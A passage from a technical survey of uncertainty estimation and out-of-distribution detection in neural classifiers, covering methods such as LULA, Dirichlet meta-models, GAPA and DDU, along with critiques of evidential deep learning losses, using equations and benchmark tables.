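$$M = \left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,\kappa(r_i, r_j)\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the confidence of a prediction, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and $\kappa$ is large for similar confidences. Suppose ten images all have a confidence of 90% and seven of the predictions are correct. With $\kappa = 1$ for equal confidences, $M$ is 0.2, the gap between the 90% confidence and the 70% accuracy.

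Huang tested the terms on CIFAR-100, using outliers from TinyImageNet. The calibration term halved the Bayesian network's calibration error, but accuracy fell gradually as the term's weight increased, and detection did not improve. The outlier term improved detection drastically. Among networks with the same level of detection, those with the calibration term were better calibrated but less accurate. Each term thus achieved its own aim but made another somewhat harder to achieve.

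To recover the losses, Huang adds a small selector network that rejects inputs for which the classifier's confidence probably does not match its accuracy. With the selector, the full objective beat the version without a calibration term on accuracy, calibration and detection together, but only when the selector accepted fewer than about half of the familiar images. Compared with a standard network, Huang reports 25% better accuracy, 20% lower calibration error and 50% better detection. These figures overstate the method's advantage, because the standard network had to label every image. Rejecting so many familiar images is a serious drawback, and the need to do so is evidence that the conflict remains when all three aims depend on the same class probabilities.

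### Small training sets

Averaging over weights should help most when data are scarce and many settings of the weights fit equally well. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this without training on outliers. For each input they sampled 500 networks and computed mutual information and the entropy of the average prediction. They also averaged the logits before softmax and computed three scores from them: the largest logit, the distance to the nearest training images in logit space, and a version of that distance that also compares classes. The table gives the average AUROC over four sets of novel images.

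| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images, ordinary | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Mutual information | – | 90.4% | – | 68.7% |
| Largest logit | 50.4% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Neighbour distance | 85.4% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Neighbour distance with classes | 87.0% | 93.8% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

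The Bayesian versions were usually better, by a wide margin on MNIST and a narrow one on CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from weights trained on ImageNet. The exception was plain neighbour distance. With only 500 MNIST images, it detected characters from other alphabets with an AUROC of 99.1% using the ordinary network and 88.3% using the Bayesian one.

The Bayesian networks also classified more accurately than the ordinary ones (95.2% against 88.3% in the MNIST columns), which might explain some of their better detection, but not all of it. With 5,000 MNIST images the accuracies were close, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but entropy still had an average AUROC of 95.6% for the Bayesian network and 79.4% for the ordinary one.

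The largest averaged logit beat mutual information and entropy on both datasets. One likely reason is that logits have an overall level, which softmax discards. Disagreement between networks still affects this score indirectly, through the averaging. If two networks give a truck logits of (4, 1) and (1, 4), the average is (2.5, 2.5), so the largest logit falls from 4 to 2.5.

Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between networks, did worst on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of only 56.4% on textures. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior they used, since mutual information worked well on MNIST with a more flexible prior. Their explanation fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument that the prior determines where sampled networks disagree. But the two experiments also differed in dataset, architecture and pretraining, so they do not isolate the effect of the prior.

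## Adding an uncertainty component to a classifier that stays fixed

DUL penalises a network for changing its predictions on outliers. A stricter approach prevents such changes by training a classifier, freezing its weights, and attaching a separate component that measures uncertainty. As long as the label comes from the frozen weights, the new component cannot reduce accuracy on noisy pictures of cats. Some of these methods, however, average over random variation before choosing a label, which weakens the guarantee. All of them are also limited to the information that the frozen network retains about an image.

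### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a Bayesian one without retraining it. The training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with weight decay included, is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. At the trained weights $\theta^*$ the loss has a minimum, so its slope is zero, and nearby it is roughly quadratic:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

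Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Taking the exponential of $-\mathcal{L}$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small.

This uncertainty about weights carries over to the output. Let $f(x)$ be the cat logit minus the dog logit, and let $J(x)$ be its gradient with respect to the weights at $\theta^*$. Treating the network as linear in its weights gives $f(x)$ a variance of

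$$v(x) = J(x)^\top H^{-1} J(x)$$

and a standard approximation for the averaged prediction is

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A higher variance moves the prediction towards fifty-fifty but never past it, so with two classes the label stays the same.

### Hidden units that change only the variance

In the ordinary Laplace approximation, the trained weights and the data fix the curvature, which leaves little to adjust. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, by Kristiadi and colleagues, introduces LULA, a method that makes the curvature trainable by adding hidden units to the trained network. The new units receive input from the original units, but every weight from a new unit to an original unit or to the output is zero.

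Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has one hidden unit with activation $h(x)$, and $f(x) = 2h(x)$. A photograph of a cat and a picture of a truck both give $h = 1.5$, so $f = 3$ and the prediction is 95% cat for both. Now add a second hidden unit with activation $\hat{h}(x)$ and an outgoing weight of zero:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = 2\,h(x) + 0\cdot\hat{h}(x) = f(x)$$

The output is the same for every image. But the Laplace approximation treats the zero as an estimate with a variance $s^2$ of its own. Changing this weight slightly changes the output by $\hat{h}(x)$ times as much, so if the weights' errors are independent, the new unit adds

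$$\hat{h}(x)^2\, s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda_0 + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\hat{h}(x_n)^2}$$

to the variance of $f(x)$. The sum runs over the training images, $p_n$ is the predicted probability of cat for image $n$, and $\lambda_0$ is the strength of the weight decay.

Suppose there are 1,000 training images, each classified with 95% confidence, and $\lambda_0 = 1$. If the new unit has an activation of 0.1 on every familiar image, including the cat, and 4 on the truck, then $s^2$ is about 0.69. The unit adds 0.007 to the variance for the cat and 11 for the truck, so the prediction stays at 95% for the cat but falls to 79% for the truck. If the unit also had an activation of 4 on the training images, $s^2$ would be only 0.0014, and the prediction for the truck would stay at 95%. A useful unit is therefore nearly inactive on familiar images, so that the training data leave its outgoing weight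 uncertain, and strongly active on unfamiliar ones.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that adding the new units leaves the output unchanged for networks of any depth. For a network with a single output and independent weight errors, they also prove that the units can only raise the variance. Untrained units raise it regardless of where the data lie. Training makes them selective by adjusting their incoming weights to minimise the average entropy of the Laplace prediction on familiar images minus its average entropy on outliers. A mask blocks updates to the original weights and the weights set to zero.

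The Laplace approximation assumes that the loss is at a minimum, but this construction doesn't guarantee that. The slope of the loss along the new weight is $\sum_n (p_n - y_n)\,\hat{h}(x_n)$, with $y_n = 1$ for cats and 0 for dogs, and this sum need not be zero. It is small when the classifier fits its training labels closely, so the error is probably minor in practice.

### What the added units achieve

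The experiments used a WideResNet-16-4, with downscaled ImageNet images as outliers. Training 512 units on CIFAR-10 took about 22 seconds on one graphics card. The detection score is the maximum class probability, and FPR95 is averaged over six sets of novel images.

| Familiar data | Accuracy, Laplace | Accuracy, with LULA | FPR95, Laplace | FPR95, with LULA | FPR95, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
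| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.1% | 97.1% | 25.5% | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 71.9% | 59.3% |

Most of the nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from one test set, images of uniform random noise, where FPR95 fell from 73.9% to 31.3%. On the other five sets it fell by 2.3 points on average, and with CIFAR-100 images as the novel data it fell only from 59.7% to 58.7%. The loss on MNIST comes from a single test set, made by scrambling and blurring the digits and rescaling their contrast, where FPR95 rose from 0.1% to 9.4%.

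A much simpler adjustment worked better on CIFAR-10. Kristiadi and colleagues also used outliers to tune a single number, the prior variance of the Laplace approximation. This lowered FPR95 to 23.7% without any new units, and adding the units lowered it only to 22.9%. On CIFAR-100 the units helped more, lowering FPR95 from 75.4% to 68.4%.

The small drops in accuracy are consistent with the proof that the output is unchanged, because the proof applies to the network at its trained weights, while the Laplace prediction averages class probabilities over many sampled weights. With three or more classes, averaging can change which class is most probable. Suppose the logits are 1 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0 for horse, and uncertainty moves the dog logit up or down by 3 with equal probability. The average prediction is 48% dog and 38% cat, although cat has the highest logit at the trained weights.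 To keep the original accuracy exactly, a user can take the label from the trained weights and use the averaged prediction only for detection.

### A small Dirichlet network on frozen layers

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, attach a second, much smaller network to the frozen classifier. It takes features from a few layers at different depths, reduces each set to $K$ numbers, combines them in a final linear layer and outputs the logarithms of Dirichlet parameters. Only this "meta-model" learns. For an image with label $y$, its loss is

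$$L = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The divergence from the flat Dirichlet equals the negative differential entropy plus a constant, so this is the same loss that the Posterior Network uses. For an image that always has the same label, the loss is smallest when $\alpha_y = 1 + 1/\lambda$ and every other parameter is 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, as in the CIFAR experiments, the target for the correct class's parameter is 1,001.

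The loss sets no target for novel images. In a Posterior Network, a normalised density determines precision, so precision falls with distance from the training data. The meta-model has no such density, so its precision on a novel image, such as a truck, depends on how the small network generalises and on when training stops.

Shen and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss worked poorly for detection, so they set aside a fifth of the training images and made damaged copies by scrambling pixels, blurring and rescaling the contrast. They stopped training when the uncertainty score best separated the clean images from the damaged ones. The method therefore needs no external outlier data, but it selects the model that is best at flagging damaged images of known classes. This cannot affect the frozen classifier's labels, but it may lead the detector to reject noisy images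 that the classifier labels correctly.

The table gives AUROC for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Novel data | Ordinary classifier, entropy | LULA | Meta-model, entropy | Meta-model, mutual information | Mutual information, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.4% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| Clothing | 90.8% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| LSUN scenes | 89.0% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
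| TinyImageNet | 87.5% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 98.1% | 88.8% |

Mutual information does much better than the entropy of the meta-model's own prediction, so the gain depends on having a second quantity besides the class probabilities. It also depends on using features from earlier layers, since with the last layer's features alone, the meta-model is only slightly better than the ordinary classifier on most datasets and slightly worse on clothing.

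The stopping rule helps by itself. When Shen and colleagues retrained only the classifier's last layer, using ordinary cross-entropy and the same stopping rule, AUROC on house numbers rose from 86.4% to 93.0%. The meta-model also scored 100.0% on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the stopping rule had used the same three corruptions, so this result is weak evidence that the meta-model can detect other kinds.

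The results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. AUROC rose from 76.2% to 94.3% on house numbers, but only from 80.1% to 81.9% on LSUN scenes, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs. The meta-model's maximum probability was also worse than the ordinary classifier's at separating correct from incorrect predicted labels, with an AUROC of 85.8% against 86.8%.

Those figures are based on each network's own errors, and the two networks can predict different labels. For example, the frozen classifier might give a picture a 95% probability of being a cat while the meta-model's mean gives it a 60% probability of being a dog. If the label comes from the classifier, accuracy is preserved exactly, but the mutual information describes the meta-model's distribution, whose mean may differ from the classifier's prediction. Using the meta-model's label removes this mismatch, but accuracy is no longer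 guaranteed to stay the same.

Sometimes the frozen network's labels don't suit the new task. Shen and colleagues also trained meta-models on top of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the new task, the meta-model reached 86.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 92.0% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from pictures of clothing by differential entropy. Retraining only the last layer gave 65.0% and 74.8%. With STL-10 as the task, the meta-model was slightly less accurate than the retrained last layer, at 47.2% against 48.1%.

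### Sampling only the last layer

A more modest form of separation keeps the features fixed and treats only the final layer as uncertain. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, compared four ways to produce many versions of that layer:

- continue gradient descent and save the weights at intervals
- do the same with random noise added to each step
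- refit the layer on random resamples of the training set
- apply dropout to the layer's inputs

Each image passes through the rest of the network only once, so even 1,000 versions of the last layer are affordable.

Brosse and colleagues tested detection by training on half of a dataset's classes and treating the other half as novel. The table shows the best AUROC in each group of methods, based on one run per method.

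| Dataset | Ordinary network | Last layer sampled | Whole network sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.6% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Sampling the last layer barely improved out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR, and sampling the whole network did little better. But leaving the features unchanged preserved classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network classified 70.5% of images correctly, compared with 70.4% to 70.7% for the last-layer methods and 67.7% to 70.0% for the whole-network methods.

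The spread between sampled layers usually predicted errors less well than the maximum of their averaged probabilities. On ImageNet, Brosse and colleagues tested only how well confidence ranks errors, and averaging the probabilities clearly helped. With two extra layers on top of the frozen features, the error rate averaged over every possible level of rejection fell from 10.3% to 9.2%.

The detection results are weak because the variance of a class's logit depends on the input only through its last-layer features. If $z$ is the vector of these features and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights for that class, the variance is $z^\top \Sigma z$, so a truck whose features match a cat's gets the same variance as the cat.

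### Fixing the mean and learning the variance

Recent methods build the classifier's fixed prediction into the probability model. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) introduced GAPA, which replaces a network's activation functions, such as ReLU, with Gaussian processes. Each process's mean equals the original function, so only the variance has to be learned or computed. One version rescales the output variance with two learned numbers, and another learns the covariance by backpropagation while the network's weights stay frozen.

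Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, remove the training step. They run the training images through the frozen network once and store the inputs $Z$ that reach an activation function $\phi$. The Gaussian process has $\phi$ itself as its prior mean and $\phi(Z)$ as its observations. The standard formula for the posterior mean at a new input $z$ is then

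$$\mu(z) = \phi(z) + A(z)\,\big[\phi(Z) - \phi(Z)\big] = \phi(z)$$

where the matrix $A(z)$ determines how much each observation would correct the prior. The observations match the prior perfectly, so there is nothing to correct. The variance does change. It is low near the stored inputs and rises with distance from them, as with the RBF kernel that D'Angelo and Henning studied, except that distance is now between activations and not between images.

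The remaining layers carry this variance to the output. A linear layer multiplies each variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. A later activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. GAPA saves time by grouping the stored inputs into clusters and using only the 50 cluster centres nearest to each new input. Using fewer of the same points can only increase the variance, so this shortcut makes the uncertainty estimates more conservative.

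Bergna and colleagues say that GAPA preserves predictions exactly. This is true of the procedure, but it depends on an approximation. When an uncertain value passes through a curved function, the average output generally differs from the output at the average input, which is what GAPA uses. For example, a ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average output of 0.4, but GAPA uses 0. This approximation keeps the original logits unchanged. As with LULA, averaging class probabilities over the logit variance could still change a label, so it is safer to take the label from the original logits.

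With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, GAPA raised AUROC from 88.5% to 93.1% on a ResNet-44 and from 92.4% to 95.3% on a ResNet-56. A Laplace approximation of the last layer reached 89.5% and 93.4%. A more elaborate Laplace method, VaLLA, reached 92.8% and 96.0%, but took about 100 times as long at test time. GAPA needs no outliers or labels. Its main drawback is the memory needed to store activations.

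Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, stored its activations from Wikipedia articles, and tested whether GAPA could distinguish other Wikipedia text from general web pages. With more than about 1,000 stored points, GAPA's mutual information did better than any uniform rescaling of the model's logits, even one chosen on the test data, while a last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance. The language model had probably seen text similar to the web pages in training, but GAPA measures distance from the data the user stored, so "unfamiliar" here means unlike the stored Wikipedia text.

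### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The methods above derive their scores from a distribution over weights, class probabilities or activations. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use two ordinary measurements instead. The entropy of the softmax output measures ambiguity, and the density of the training features around an image measures familiarity. The procedure, DDU, has four steps:

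1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy, using an architecture that keeps different images apart in feature space.
2. Freeze it, pass the training images through once, and compute the mean and covariance of the last-layer features for each class.
3. For a new image with features $z$, compute the density $q(z) = \sum_k q(k)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, m_k, S_k)$, where $q(k)$ is the share of training images in class $k$, and $m_k$ and $S_k$ are that class's mean and covariance.
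4. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar. If it is high, trust the softmax prediction and use its entropy to judge ambiguity.

Softmax entropy cannot measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, the two networks disagree about the truck, yet each is more confident about the truck than about the blurred animal. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble has the same total uncertainty on two images but higher mutual information on one, at least one member must have lower entropy on that image than on the other.

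The Gaussians could also do both jobs in principle, since Bayes' theorem turns class densities into class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues explain why this works badly. For any joint model of features and labels,

$$\log q(k, z) = \log q(k \mid z) + \log q(z)$$

Good classification requires a high first term on the right-hand side, and good density estimation requires a high second term. A single Gaussian per class is generally not flexible enough to maximise both.

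Suppose the network produces a single feature. Half the dogs have the value −2 and half 0, while half the cats have the value 1 and half 9. A softmax layer can learn a threshold at 0.5, which separates the classes perfectly. The Gaussian fitted to the dogs has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the one fitted to the cats has mean 5 and standard deviation 4. At a value of 1, where every training image was a cat, these Gaussians give a 53% probability of cat. But a value of 40 has very low density under both Gaussians, so they can be used to detect that it is unlike anything in the training set, whereas the softmax layer would confidently classify it as a cat. DDU therefore uses the softmax layer only to classify and the Gaussians only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

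The density cannot separate novel images from familiar ones if the network gives both similar features, a failure called feature collapse. To prevent it, DDU uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones, with clothing as the novel data. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which used neither method, but not in a ResNet-18 that used both.

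The table gives AUROC for a WideResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Familiar and novel data | Softmax entropy | Energy | DDU density | Ensemble of five, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.4% | 94.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 88.4% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 81.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

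DDU matched the ensemble with a fraction of the computation, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 96.0%, the same as an ordinary network's. ImageNet was much harder. On ImageNet-O, a set of novel images selected to fool classifiers, DDU scored 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 51.7% with a VGG-16, where guessing would score 50%.

An experiment on choosing which images to label gives better evidence that the density ignores ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five that seemed most unfamiliar, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above 50% because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

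DDU is still in use. *probly* (2026) describes a software library for uncertainty methods that includes DDU, with the same two scores and no combined total. By default, the library uses softmax entropy to decide which predictions to withhold. That default ignores the density, so a confidently misclassified truck would not be withheld unless the user checks the density separately.

### Guarantees and data requirements

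| Method | When the label stays the same | Data for the uncertainty component |
|---|---|---|
| LULA | If it comes from the trained weights and not from the average | Familiar images and outliers |
| Dirichlet meta-model | If it comes from the frozen classifier | Labelled training images and damaged copies of some of them |
| Last-layer sampling | Usually, but averaging can change it | Labelled training images |
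| GAPA | If it comes from the original logits | Unlabelled training images |
| DDU | Always, once the network is trained | Labelled training images |

Only LULA trains on outliers, so the other methods cannot learn the accidental properties of an outlier set, such as compression artefacts. The meta-model's stopping rule could still favour a score that responds to its three kinds of damage.

### What frozen features can no longer show

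A component that reads only frozen features cannot recover a difference that the features have lost. The total variation distance makes this precise. Let $T$ be the distance between the features of familiar images and those of novel images, meaning the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of feature space. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images must then accept at least $0.95 - T$ of the novel ones:

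$$\text{FPR95} \geq 0.95 - T$$

If $T$ is 0.6, no component can bring FPR95 below 35%. Real features rarely match exactly, so $T$ may be close to 1 even when a truck and a cat have nearly identical features. Performance is then limited in practice by how small a difference the component can learn to detect without training on any trucks.

Each layer computes its features from earlier ones, so $T$ can shrink with depth but never grow. This fits the meta-model's results on house numbers, where AUROC was 90.6% using only the last layer and 100.0% using several layers. Low-level differences in colour and texture may be present in early layers but missing from the last. Early layers help less when novel images look like familiar ones at every level.

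Training the features and the detector together, as the Posterior Network does, avoids this limit but risks making classification worse. DDU instead constrains the features before they are frozen, so it cannot be added with full effect to every finished classifier. Bergna and colleagues applied it to a plain two-layer network without residual connections. With MNIST as the familiar data and clothing as the novel data, its AUROC was 92.1%, hardly above the unmodified network's 91.9%, though it did much better with the datasets swapped. The constraint may also harm classification in a way that freezing cannot undo. Charpentier and colleagues found that forcing a network to keep different inputs apart lowered its accuracy on covariate-shifted images, so a classifier prepared for DDU could already be worse at labelling a noisy image of a cat before anyone fits the density.

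## Do the separated scores measure what their names say

A score can separate trucks from cats without measuring uncertainty. Distributional uncertainty and model uncertainty both represent missing knowledge, so they should shrink on images like the training data as the training set grows, and they should not depend on a setting chosen for convenience. Common ways of training a Dirichlet output produce estimates that fail both requirements. Networks that sample their weights have the related problem that their estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty often rise and fall together.

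### Why labels leave the spread open

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) reduces the question to a coin toss. If annotators label one blurred picture many times and choose cat half the time, the network only has to learn the probability of cat.

With a flat prior, Bayes' theorem gives Dirichlet parameters of (6, 6) after five cat and five dog labels. The probability of cat then has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.14. After 5,000 labels of each kind, the parameters are (5001, 5001). The mean is still one half, but the belief is much firmer, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

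A network that minimises a loss need not reach either answer. The table shows the best output under three common losses.

| Method | 5 cat and 5 dog labels | 5,000 labels of each |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem, flat prior | (6, 6) | (5001, 5001) |
| Cross-entropy of the mean | (c, c) for any c | (c, c) for any c |
| Cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet | (c, c) with c growing without limit | the same |
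| Averaged cross-entropy with a penalty, λ = 0.01 | (51, 51) | (51, 51) |

The cross-entropy of the mean is 0.693 for both (1, 1) and (5001, 5001), so the labels fit all these Dirichlets equally well. But averaging the loss over the Dirichlet favours larger parameters. The averaged loss is 1 for (1, 1), 0.746 for (5, 5) and 0.698 for (50, 50), and it keeps falling towards 0.693 as the parameters grow. The best output under this loss is therefore complete certainty about the class probabilities, even after ten labels.

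The usual fix, used in evidential networks and the Posterior Network, is to penalize moving away from the flat Dirichlet, with weight $\lambda$. The best parameter for class $k$ is then $1 + p_k/\lambda$, where $p_k$ is the share of labels for that class, so the parameter does not depend on the number of labels.

Setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of labels would reproduce Bayes' theorem exactly. But a photograph usually has one label, and nobody knows how many labels on other photographs should count as evidence about it. Bengs and colleagues add that a designer who lowers $\lambda$ as the data grow is again controlling the uncertainty from outside.

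Their simulation of the coin toss supports only part of the argument. They used squared error in place of cross-entropy and measured the spread in bits, from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. Without a penalty, the spread was 0 at every sample size, as they had proved. With $\lambda = 1$ and a fair coin, it fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. But their formula applies the penalty once per toss, so the number of tosses should cancel and the spread should stay the same. The simulated spread seems to depend on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$: it was 8.19 both for 100 tosses with $\lambda = 1$ and for 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$. The simulation probably applied one penalty to the whole dataset, in which case uncertainty does shrink with more data, as it should.

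A different loss might seem to offer a way out. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that none will. Suppose a learner's actual belief about the class probabilities $\mu$ is the distribution $Q$, with mean $\bar\mu$, and its output is $\hat{Q}$. For any loss $L$ that compares the output with a label, the expected loss is

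$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{y} \mu_y\, L(\hat{Q}, y)\Big] = \sum_{y} \bar\mu_y\, L(\hat{Q}, y)$$

The expected loss of an output depends on the learner's belief only through that belief's mean. The beliefs (6, 6) and (5001, 5001) have the same mean, so any output has the same expected loss under both. No loss can therefore make reporting the learner's actual belief the single best output in both cases. Bengs and colleagues conclude more generally that there "seems to be" no loss that encourages honest second-order distributions as cross-entropy encourages honest class probabilities.

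Neither paper tested Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), but the argument is relevant to it. For labelled images, DUL's published objective uses only ordinary cross-entropy, the first loss in the table. The labels therefore do not determine DUL's precision, which comes from the starting network and the penalty on outliers.

### Retraining as a yardstick

A loss with the wrong minimum might still give reasonable results in practice, and checking this requires a reference to compare the network with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution, built by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary network on it, and recording its prediction for a given input. The spread of these predictions measures how much the prediction depends on which training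 data were drawn.

In the coin toss, the reference is the standard deviation of the share of cat labels, which is 0.16 for ten labels and 0.005 for 10,000, close to the Bayesian values. The penalised output (51, 51) has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, which understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three with ten labels and overstates it by a factor of ten with 10,000.

Jürgens and colleagues ran the test on an artificial two-class problem with one input, $x$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the first class was $0.5 + 0.4\sin 2\pi x$. They built the reference from 100 resampled training sets and compared it with small networks of the same design that output a two-class Dirichlet. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and tested inputs up to 1, so half the test range had no training data.

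Networks trained with the averaged loss produced intervals with almost no width. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. None of the six values of $\lambda$ tried, from 0 to 0.5, removed the mismatch. With the cross-entropy of the mean, the result depended on the random starting weights. Across 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely, as expected if the labels do not determine them.

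Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". The choice of $\lambda$ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and the network can only distribute that total among them. Giving some examples more uncertainty than others may be enough for detection, but the total does not indicate how much the network has learned.

The reference is debatable because it depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true uncertainty. Retrained networks can also make the same wrong predictions far from the data, as D'Angelo and Henning's work on priors suggests. The test is most convincing near the training data, where the reference closely matches what Bayesian statistics would give.

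Methods that sample networks are not necessarily better. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on three artificial two-class datasets. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four neural network methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence away from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their datasets, but the result is evidence that the Dirichlet output is not the only cause of the problem.

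### A precision fixed in advance

For large classifiers, the most precise version of the critique comes from Shen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on whether evidential deep learning is a mirage. They showed that several objectives with different motivations are the same objective in disguise. The Posterior Network's loss and a loss derived from variational inference both match the reverse loss of Malinin and Gales without its outlier term. For a familiar image, the ideal output is

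$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0(x) = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. This is the coin-toss result applied to every image. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the target precision is 110, whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. Evidential networks trained with squared error also have a fixed target, but it has no simple formula.

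Shen and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 proofs of Bengs and colleagues, who treated the differential entropy of a single point as zero instead of minus infinity. With the correct value, any penalty rules out complete certainty. The main criticism still holds, because the remaining uncertainty does not shrink with more data. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on growing amounts of real data, test accuracy rose while the average mutual information stayed almost constant.

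Data uncertainty is unreliable for the same reason. Suppose every annotator calls a clear picture a cat, so its true data uncertainty is zero. With two classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is (11, 1), and the formula for data uncertainty gives 0.25 nats. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the target is (101, 1), and the formula gives 0.05 nats for the same picture and labels.

Maohao Shen, the lead author, earlier led the work on the Dirichlet meta-model, which adds a small Dirichlet network to a frozen classifier and uses this kind of loss. Its target for the correct class on CIFAR was 1,001 because $\lambda$ was 0.001, not because it was trained on a thousand relevant labels. The meta-model's good detection results remain valid, but its mutual information does not show how much more data would help.

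Detection can work because it only needs familiar images to have higher precision than novel ones. The objective gives familiar images a precision of about $1/\lambda$. If training includes outliers, their target precision is $K$. Since energy is minus the logarithm of precision, these targets correspond to the two margins in the energy penalty of Liu and colleagues:

$$m_{\text{in}} = \ln \lambda, \qquad m_{\text{out}} = -\ln K$$

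For CIFAR-10 and $\lambda = 0.001$, the margins are −6.9 and −2.3. On this view, $\lambda$ sets the size of a gap. Shen and colleagues tried four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values generally improved detection. This result makes sense for a detector but is hard to justify if $1/\lambda$ represents the amount of evidence.

The energy comparison explains less about networks trained without outliers, because their loss sets no target for a truck. Yet Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from either training on outliers or estimating density on real data. Much of the detection performance must therefore come from how the networks happen to generalise.

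To fix this, they bring back model uncertainty. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of those networks' class probabilities. This addresses the missing incentive directly because the retrained networks provide examples of class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues had noted that learning a distribution over class probabilities would require such examples, while ordinary datasets contain only labels.

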